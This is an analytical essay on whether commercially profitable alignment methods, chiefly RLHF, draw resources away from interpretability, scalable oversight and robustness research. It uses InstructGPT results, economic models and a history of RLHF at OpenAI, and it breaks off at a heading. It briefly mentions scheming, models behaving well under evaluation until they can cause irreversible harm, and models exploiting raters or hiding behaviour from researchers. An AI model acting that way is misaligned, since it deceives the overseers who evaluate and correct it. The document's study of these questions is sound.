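# Whether commercially useful alignment methods crowd out other AI safety research

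## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and is one part of the wider field of AI safety. Its best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a second model, which has learned to predict human preferences. RLHF began as safety research, but it also made chatbots more helpful, and AI companies now treat it as an ordinary step in building a product.

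Some people in the field conclude from that success that companies pay for the alignment research that improves their products, and that money and talent follow. They argue that research into dangers that customers do not notice, or that have not arrived yet, gets what is left. A harsher version of the argument is that RLHF was always capabilities work (work on making AI more powerful) labeled as safety.

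In an exchange on the online forum LessWrong, on the page of a user called ceselder, one participant argues that alignment is already commercially useful because customers want systems that follow instructions and do not leak personal information. The same participant thinks poor alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling AI agents. Another partly agrees, but doubts that the argument extends to research on a model's inner workings or on preventing scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers never intended. Both views could be correct, because they concern different research.

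### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described this mismatch as a form of misalignment, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

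Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. It includes RLHF, imitation of good examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where an answer can be right or wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training. Because RLHF is only one part of post-training, this does not show how much of those gains came from RLHF.

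Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI carried out RLHF in three steps with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. In the last step, which used no new human labels, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

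Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the final step as a maximisation. In simplified notation, training looks for the parameters $w$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_w}[\,r(x) + c_w(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is an output of the model under training, $p_w$ is the model's output distribution with parameters $w$, $r(x)$ is the reward model's score, and $c_w(x)$ is a correction term, such as a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The expectation sign means that the formula averages over outputs. The formula reflects whether an answer is true or harmless only so far as the reward model has learned this from human approval, so an answer that raters wrongly like scores well.

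OpenAI called the resulting model InstructGPT. The raters preferred the outputs of its 175-billion-parameter version to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. The same training lowered scores on some public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time given up to make a system safer, and they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. When the safer system is also more useful, the tax is negative and companies need no persuading to adopt the system.

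### Research without an obvious buyer

Three other lines of work come up repeatedly in the complaint. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge without help. In one proposal, two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Worst-case robustness means behaving acceptably on rare, unfamiliar or hostile inputs, as opposed to behaving well on average.

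The boundaries between these fields are unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term for making effective use of limited human supervision, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. RLHF arguably fits the older definition, since a reward model uses a few thousand human judgements to score any number of outputs. In the newer sense, scalable oversight is what developers will need once RLHF stops working, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts published papers by topic and puts RLHF and its proposed successors in one category.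 Treating that whole category as "profitable" research therefore miscounts some of the work that is supposedly crowded out.

### Four claims

The complaint contains four claims, and people often argue for one by citing evidence for another.

- The adoption claim: companies took up RLHF because it improved their products.
- The underprovision claim: research without a product payoff receives less than its value to society warrants. Product payoff means the gain in revenue, users or avoided losses that a company expects from a piece of research.
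- The crowding-out claim: growth in the profitable kind of research causes the unprofitable kind to receive less than it otherwise would.
- The capabilities claim: RLHF research was capabilities work under another name.

Any one of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. For example, suppose companies adopted RLHF only because users liked the results, governments and foundations generously funded all the safety research that companies ignored, and RLHF made models safer without making them more powerful. Then only the adoption claim would be true.

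Underprovision of safety can occur without RLHF. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it is not fully compensated for the surplus its investment creates.

Crowding out can also occur when the other parts of the claim are false, as long as it is worded as "profitable research draws resources away" and not as "profitable research causes the shortfall", which presupposes a shortfall. If interpretability had been fashionable and had more staff than its results justified, losing some of them to RLHF would be crowding out without underprovision. That could happen even if companies had adopted RLHF out of conviction and not to improve their products. The capabilities claim could likewise be true on its own, since RLHF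 research could have served mainly to make AI more powerful even if companies adopted it chiefly to satisfy regulators and no other field lacked money.

The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. If there is only underprovision, the remedy is to pay for the missing work, either with push funding, which pays for research in advance, or with pull funding, which rewards a successful result. Discouraging RLHF would not help. If there is crowding out, a grant for one more RLHF project may do harm by drawing away someone who would have worked on interpretability. The opposite effect is also possible. A company that profits from RLHF may build up safety staff and tools that it would never have had otherwise, which economists call crowding in.

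### What evidence would bear on each

The adoption claim is the easiest to test, because companies' decisions leave evidence. Launch decisions that depended on user ratings would support it, as would companies dropping RLHF wherever it failed to improve the product. Continued use of RLHF where it reduced sales would count against it. The InstructGPT ratings show that a commercial motive existed, but not that it was decisive. That motive applied to the later training steps as well as the demonstrations, since about 73% of the time raters chose InstructGPT over a version trained on demonstrations alone. Delaney and colleagues list three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product. If payoff is defined broadly enough to include all three, since scandals and fines are losses too, almost the only motive that could refute the claim is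 the convictions of staff and leaders. Delaney and colleagues left those convictions out of their analysis, but noted that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies they studied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI).

Underprovision is hard to establish because calling the amount of research "too little" requires a standard for how much is enough. High returns on the last dollar spent, or good projects that find no funder, would support the claim. Unclaimed grant money, or extra spending that yields nothing, would weigh against it. The available evidence is mostly opinion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to prioritise safety research "more" or "much more", compared with 68% a year earlier. When the examples in the question included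 unfair or biased decisions by AI, the total stayed the same but fewer respondents chose "much more". This is consistent with a belief that rare, severe risks are more neglected. However, the question covered safety research as a whole, and respondents did not have to say what society should give up to pay for it.

The capabilities claim has two readings, one about effects and one about intentions. A capabilities externality is the contribution that safety research makes, intended or not, to more powerful or more profitable AI. Evidence of a large externality would be abilities that RLHF created and cheaper training could not, or a clear acceleration of the industry. Evidence against one would be signs that other teams were about to develop the same method anyway, or that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Claims about intentions need support from documents and testimony,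 because a researcher can aim at safety and still speed up the industry. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that RLHF as practised contributes more to product development, and to companies' public assurances, than to the level of safety they want. It bases this on the lack of any guarantee about who gives the feedback and how diverse they are, which is a criticism of current practice and little evidence of why anyone did the original research. Ouyang and colleagues also measured some improvements that count as safety on most definitions. The model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, and it invented information in 21% of answers instead of 41% on tasks that required keeping to a supplied text. They found no significant improvement in bias. The same work can advance both safety and capabilities, and Delaney and colleagues concede that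 no clear boundary separates the two kinds of research.

Crowding out is the hardest of the four to show, because it depends on what a company would have spent if RLHF did not exist, which nobody can observe. Budget shares are not enough to show it. Suppose a company with 20 people on RLHF and 10 on interpretability grows to 60 and 15. Interpretability has fallen from a third of the staff to a fifth, but it has gained five people. Without RLHF, the company might have put 25 people on interpretability, or it might have gone bankrupt and employed none. A fall in the number of people on interpretability would be more suggestive, but disappointing results could also explain it.

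Better evidence would come from an event that made RLHF more valuable at some companies but not at comparable ones. If interpretability research then shrank only at the affected companies, that would suggest crowding out, while growth only there would suggest crowding in. Records of managers moving people or computing power from one team to the other would also help, if they showed that nobody refilled the posts. Such evidence is scarce because there are only a few leading AI companies, and the success of ChatGPT changed the prospects of all of them at about the same time. Funders face the same uncertainty when they judge a grant's additionality, the share of it that pays for work nobody would otherwise have done.

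### Other explanations for a lopsided portfolio

Whether a research portfolio looks lopsided depends on how one divides it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects the harms of products already in use. By that division, alignment as a whole is favoured. Even if the imbalance is the one in the original complaint, displacement by profitable work is only one possible cause, and at least three others could produce the same imbalance.

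Some problems are easier to make progress on than others, so a problem can persist even with plenty of funding. RLHF targets the approval of raters, which a team can measure within days. Robustness has remained difficult despite real effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers, cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack requires.

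Funders and researchers may also judge some approaches less promising. The same agenda calls it unclear whether interpretability has much practical value beyond what simpler methods offer. It warns that scalable oversight is useful for more than safety, since developers could use it to build systems beyond what people can monitor. It uses "safetywashing" for research that invokes safety without any net benefit to it. If those doubts are right, modest spending on these fields could be sensible. They also make it harder to divide research into profitable and unprofitable, because a method for supervising very capable systems might have great commercial value. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the promise of each approach out of their study, so their count of papers cannot show whether a field is neglected or unpromising.

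Finally, some work goes unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which draws on accounts from current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, expresses confidence that leading companies keep some of their safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. Lack of time may explain most of it. Other possible reasons are a wish to keep useful results from competitors and a reluctance to publicise a problem without a solution. The unpublished work is unlikely to be a random sample. As Delaney and colleagues point out, interpretability is fairly unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness results would show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, and results that make a system more capable may help a rival. A count of papers could therefore overstate interpretability's share of the companies' safety research and understate the share that improves products.

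## Why a company would pay for some safety research and not for other kinds

A finding that helps a company's rivals as much as the company itself is a poor investment, whether or not the company publishes it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private companies probably spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and insuring companies against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Second, a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, so any charge for using it keeps some people from benefiting. Third, a company can capture only part of the value of its findings.

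The last reason is the most relevant to safety research. Arrow observed that using information tends to reveal it, that employees who change jobs take it with them, and that no workable patent law could charge everyone who builds on it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and then they don't need to pay. Society gains when existing findings leak in these ways, but a company that expects leaks has less reason to do the research in the first place.

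Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, whose only product is information for other researchers. A good deal of interpretability fits that description. Rivals could copy RLHF too, since OpenAI described its recipe in a paper, but OpenAI could sell access to the resulting model and earn money while others caught up. So whether a company can sell a product that uses the finding may matter more than whether rivals can copy it. Companies also miss out on some of the value of safety research for a reason Arrow did not discuss. If a technique prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects were never the company's customers, and the company gains only by avoiding its own share of the losses.

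Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies not guided by profit and loss, should finance research. He found it much harder to say how much they should spend. His best suggestion was to estimate the returns on past research and spend more when they exceeded the returns available elsewhere. This is little help with dangers that have not arrived, because research on them has no record of returns. His argument also supports only the claim that companies underfund research. It implies that they underfund RLHF research too, though by less, and it does not show that RLHF research takes resources from other safety research.

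### Effort goes where someone measures it

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding one task can displace work on another. It studies an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Its main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for the same attention and the employer cannot measure an important one, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if another task can be measured well.

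Raters' preferences provide a convenient measure of progress in RLHF. The best outcome of research on rare disasters is that nothing happens, which makes it hard to justify promoting the researchers. If pay and promotion depend on user ratings, ambitious researchers will drift towards work that raises those ratings, even if nobody cuts another team's budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe how an employer can encourage the unmeasured task. It can weaken the reward for the measured one, or it can separate the jobs, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another person the rest. An interpretability team with its own staff and steady salaries roughly fits the second arrangement. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. Their model also allows for people who enjoy some of their work and do it without a bonus, which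 surely describes many safety researchers.

All of this concerns employees. It applies to executives dividing a research budget only to the extent that investors or directors judge them by results that are easy to measure. That seems likely at a company raising billions of dollars, but it is an extra assumption.

### Too many people on the best problems

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model companies choosing which problems to work on, and find that a competitive market puts too many resources into the areas with the highest returns, where the payoff to society is also high. In an earlier version, Squintani and Hopenhayn (2016) note that this bias would remain even if innovators' profits equalled the social value of their innovations.

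*The Direction of Innovation*, a seminar abstract by Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017), argues that the market ignores the future value of an unsolved problem. If every company left a good problem alone for a year, it would still be there to solve, but a company that waits risks a rival solving it first. Companies therefore rush to work on the same good problems and neglect others.

RLHF could therefore have been both valuable to society and overcrowded. Of the theories so far, this one comes closest to the crowding-out claim, because it assumes a fixed supply of researchers, so those who rush into a popular field have to leave another. But it fits safety imperfectly, because solving a safety problem may be less valuable if dangerous systems arrive first. In that case, society should also want the problem solved quickly.

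In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find two other distortions. Companies race towards easy projects of lower value, and they take on difficult projects where they can keep a larger share of the social value. Patents and prizes may fail to correct them, because a good policy would have to account for inventions that companies could have made but did not. A prize for the year's best safety result might have the same weakness.

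### A company with 100 researchers

None of these theories says how much interpretability a company gives up when RLHF becomes more profitable. A small model makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. Suppose a company has $N$ researchers. It puts $x$ of them on product-relevant safety work such as RLHF and $y$ on other safety work such as interpretability, and chooses the split that solves

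$$\max_{x,\,y}\; a\sqrt{x} + b\sqrt{y} \quad \text{with} \quad x + y = N.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ stand for how much the company values each kind of work. They cover everything it cares about: revenue, the reputation and regulation incentives that Delaney and colleagues list, and the convictions of its leaders. The square roots mean that each additional researcher adds less than the one before. At the best split the last researcher in each group adds the same amount, so $a/(2\sqrt{x}) = b/(2\sqrt{y})$, which gives

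$$\frac{x}{y} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^2, \qquad y = \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}\,N.$$

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Staff $N$ | Product-relevant $x$ | Other $y$ | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Product-relevant work doubles in value | 6 | 1 | 100 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| Staff also grows to 370 | 6 | 1 | 370 | 360 | 10 | 2.7% |
| Staff grows to 740 | 6 | 1 | 740 | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
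| Other work doubles in value too | 6 | 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Other work halves in value | 6 | 0.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

If the staff stays fixed at 100, doubling the value of RLHF crowds out the other work, which shrinks from 10 researchers to an average of 2.7. If the company grows to 370 researchers, the other work is back at 10. Beyond 370, it has more people than it started with, although its share stays at 2.7%.

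There is a reason why the break-even point is 370. Suppose the company can hire as many researchers as it likes at a cost of $w$ each, and subtracts that cost from the value of their work. Each group then grows until its last member adds exactly $w$, which gives

$$x = \left(\frac{a}{2w}\right)^2, \qquad y = \left(\frac{b}{2w}\right)^2.$$

The formula for $y$ does not include $a$, the value of product-relevant work. If $w$ is such that the company wanted 100 researchers at the start, it will want 370 after $a$ doubles, and 10 of them will still do the other work. Crowding out in this model comes only from scarcity, either because demand for RLHF researchers raises the cost of all researchers or because the company cannot find enough people or chips at any price. If it can hire only 200 researchers, for instance, $y$ falls to 5.4.

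If costs stay the same, growth alone is not enough for commercially useful alignment methods to crowd in other safety research. Crowding in could happen at a young company that wanted more than 100 researchers from the beginning but could not raise the money. Profits from RLHF would let it hire the interpretability researchers it had wanted.

The last two rows of the table cover RLHF's effect on the other work. RLHF may make interpretability easier, for example by producing assistants that help with experiments. If that doubles $b$, nobody leaves the other work even if the total staff is fixed. RLHF may also make interpretability harder, for example by teaching models to hide the behaviour that researchers are looking for. If that halves $b$, the company would need 1,450 researchers to keep 10 on the other work. But a harder problem may also be more urgent, and a worried company would then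 raise $b$, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that researchers are interchangeable, that the company knows what each kind of work is worth, and that there is only one company and one period. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of square roots. If returns diminish faster, with fourth roots in place of square roots, doubling $a$ cuts $y$ by about 55% instead of 73%. If they diminish more slowly, with both terms raised to the power of three quarters, the cut is about 94%. Still, it is fairly clear what to find out: how quickly a company can add staff and computing power without driving up their cost, and whether RLHF helps or hinders the other research.

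Whether the other work is underprovided depends on its value to society. Suppose society values it at 4, where the company values it at 1, and they agree on the value of product-relevant work. The best split for society puts 64 of the 100 researchers on the other work, so the company's 10 is far too few even before any researchers are displaced. If product-relevant work then doubles in value for both society and the company, society's ideal falls from 64 to about 31. Some movement towards RLHF would then be desirable, but far less than a shift that leaves only 2.7 researchers on the other work.

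### Safety that pays for itself

The most optimistic reply to the complaint is that companies' pursuit of profit can help safety research. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post from the software company AE Studio, argues that some alignment techniques make a system more capable, so companies will adopt them out of self-interest. James Brady of Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, has called such gains "alignment windfalls". The post's main example is RLHF, which it argues the leading companies adopted because they could not compete without it, and probably not out of sincere fear of catastrophe. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models below about 10 billion parameters, a loss known as an alignment tax.

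In the model's terms, the proposal is to find safety research that belongs in $x$. Researchers who worry about deception or loss of control would look for techniques that address those dangers and also improve the product. In the best case, a technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction and improve performance so much that nobody could build advanced AI competitively without it. The post calls the idea speculative, and its candidates include rewarding each step of a model's reasoning and building regard for others into an agent's goals. The attitude behind the proposal seems fairly common. In AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

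One reader of the post pointed out that a company has to compare a technique with the other things it could buy. If ordinary capability research improves the product more cheaply, money spent on alignment is still a cost, however useful the result. Another reader argued that RLHF trains for both helpfulness and harmlessness, because raters reward answers for each. Raters told to reward only helpfulness would probably produce a model that many customers found more capable. The authors replied that the difference between GPT-4 and its base model goes far beyond refusals. Both points can be true, because RLHF as a whole can have a negative alignment tax while its harmlessness training has a positive one. A company that cared only about profit would then keep using RLHF but reduce the harmlessness training wherever customers and regulators did not insist on it.

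The strongest objection is that "alignment tax" has two meanings: how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI, and how much harder it is to build a safe version of a very powerful AI than a dangerous one. The first can be negative while the second is large and positive, and the authors agreed in the comments that one does not imply the other. The InstructGPT ratings are good evidence about the first but little evidence about the second, because raters were judging answers they could read and mostly understand. A low-cost fix for a chatbot that ignores instructions does not show how hard it would be to supervise a system whose work no person can check.

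Companies can pay for unprofitable safety research out of their profits, which is the fallback argument in the optimistic case, but a profit-seeking company would not do so automatically. Under the hiring formula above, higher earnings from RLHF do not raise the value of interpretability to the company. Profits help if the company was short of money before, or if its leaders care about safety for its own sake and can now afford to act on it. The second condition probably holds to some extent at some companies, and their rivals' reactions then matter too.

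### When better systems are harder to make safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model such rivals as developers in a race. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. Leaving out the labels for individual developers, the two are

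$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so $s = 3$ means three chances in four of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure productivity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly returns diminish. $\theta$ is the safety tax. When it is high, every gain in performance makes the same level of safety harder to reach. When it is zero or negative, there is no penalty. Self-driving cars may be an example of this second case, since few people would buy an unsafe one.

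If a developer multiplies both amounts by $c$, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Growth therefore makes the system safer only if $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta\beta$. Jensen and colleagues accordingly find that, among identical developers, more expensive computing power improves safety exactly when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameters but did not prove it. They also acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does.

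Under the formula, how to read the table above depends on $\theta$. This example treats researchers like computing power and sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half. If $\theta$ is 0, only the number of people on the other safety work matters, so the company is as safe with 370 researchers as it was with 100. If $\theta$ is 1, the odds depend only on the ratio of $y$ to $x$, and doubling $a$ halves them however many people the company hires. A falling share is therefore a reason to worry when $\theta$ is high, even if nobody has left the other work.

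The race also complicates the idea of paying for safety from profits. In the model, helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes disaster more likely, because its advantage can push a rival to neglect safety and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added risk. A very large subsidy to a single developer makes disaster less likely, because nobody else can compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. This last result strictly holds only if developers value performance solely for winning, and not also because they want powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

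### Where more computing power for safety could come from

Product-relevant safety work competes with other safety research for resources, and so does the rest of a lab's work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a lab's computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, and asks which of the other two should give some up when safety needs more. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In the model, the danger of losing control grows with capability, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the probability of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any advance can take.

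At the start, capability research gets 50% of computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, that the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking the figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If customers are allowed to lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have had during the period, the safety share can rise to about 15% using only computing power taken from customers. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 58%, or to 51% if the lab does most of the extra safety work early.

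Whether capability research should also give up computing power depends on whether customers can use its chips at the end of the period, when it no longer needs them. If the chips can go straight to customers, finishing late does more harm, and it is better to take the computing power from customers. If customers cannot use the chips, delay does less harm and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers' eventual share of computing power passes 63.5%. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. It reverses if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, or under a different assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value to customers.

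With square-root returns, the best shares in Gan's model are proportional to the squared values, as in the staffing model, except that the values change over time. But the lab in the paper simply carries out the regulator's plan, so the result concerns what a lab should give up, not what a profit-seeking lab would give up. The model also has only one kind of safety research, so it cannot show RLHF displacing interpretability. It does raise the possibility that when an interpretability team is short of chips, they have gone to serving customers or to capability research, in which case cutting RLHF might not get them back.

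Gan also considers safety research that makes AI more capable as a side effect. Without this side effect, a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works loses at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe risk compared with the best choice among the same options. With it, the loss reaches 5.9 points in the main case. Customers give up less when safety work also speeds up progress, so a regulator who knew about the side effect could have chosen more safety work.

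## How RLHF moved from safety research into products

Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, one of his early proposals, he assumed a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm was available and asked how to build a system that acts on its user's values. He wanted such schemes to be scalable, so that a system would reliably become more helpful as it became more capable.

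Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because a model might behave well under evaluation until it could do sudden, irreversible harm. He wanted to work on fixes, but most machine-learning researchers he spoke to raised a more practical objection, that human judgements cost too much to train on. RLHF was partly an attempt to prove them wrong.

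At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered having a program imitate human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people without special expertise to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement without seeing the score, from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. People could teach them some complicated new behaviours with about an hour of their time. In one example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers trained agents in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

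None of this was close to a product, but Christiano and colleagues already had a practical use in mind in 2017. Besides arguing for cheaper human oversight, they wrote that people would have to communicate complex goals to AI systems before the systems could be useful in the real world. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the method into a wider research plan that separated learning what the user wants from training a system to achieve it.

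### The move to language

Christiano tried RLHF on a small language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both took about two and a half times as long as planned. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants, and the AI then learns to produce such answers by itself. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then work on debate, the form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems criticise each other. He started a larger team in 2018 to train language models.

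That team published its first RLHF results the following year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described learning from human judgements about language as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe" for real tasks. With only 5,000 human comparisons, the models learned to continue a text in a positive or vividly descriptive style. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 comparisons and mostly learned to copy whole sentences while skipping the irrelevant opening. The raters liked these summaries very much, but the team suspected that the models were exploiting the raters' rules of thumb.

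After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback (2020)*, the team refined RLHF on Reddit posts until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which became a separate team. Others worked on summarising entire books, because raters would struggle to check those summaries without help from an AI. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over.

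This split is a documented case of people moving from longer-term alignment research to product work. It is weak evidence of crowding out, because it doesn't show whether OpenAI replaced them, and the book project went ahead anyway. It also shows that RLHF had no obvious product payoff for its first few years. A company that in 2017 funded only safety research with a clear commercial use would probably not have funded RLHF.

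### What the InstructGPT experiment compared

OpenAI had already given customers access to a version of InstructGPT through its API in January 2021. That version was trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues collected prompts that customers typed into it through a test page and used them, along with prompts written by the contractors, to train and evaluate the RLHF models. They tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or answering questions.

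The contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, had passed a screening test on recognising harmful and sensitive material. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person judge each comparison. A second group of raters, who had taken no screening test and produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The preference for InstructGPT therefore didn't depend on the tastes of the people who had trained it, although both groups came from the same two suppliers.

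Each rater ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once, which gave the reward model between six and 36 pairs to learn from. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_1$ and a rejected answer $y_2$, training made this quantity as small as possible on average:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first of two answers is 50% if their scores are equal and about 73% if the first scores one point higher.

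The table gives the results for the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, against other models of the same size.

| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
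| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3, so the comparison behind the 71% figure was not careless. Even with that prompt, the full-sized GPT-3 lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The small model did not necessarily know as much as the large one, because raters were judging how well each answered customers' requests, and GPT-3 often failed to treat a request as something to answer. Customers had written many of the prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

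The alignment tax on public tests consisted of losses in reading comprehension, in choosing a plausible continuation of a passage, and in translating French into English. To mix in the original text-prediction training, Ouyang and colleagues changed what the last stage of training maximised:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

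The first part rewards answers that the reward model scores highly and penalizes the model, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the demonstration model. The second part, of strength $\gamma$, rewards the model for predicting passages $z$ from the original training text. Adding it reduced the performance losses on every test and took the model past GPT-3 at continuing passages, and raters didn't like the answers noticeably less. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising $\beta$ instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the reading tests.

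Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, only 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken, and training on demonstrations alone took 4.9. A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion calculations per second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models.

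The safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They had told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

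### Larger models lost less

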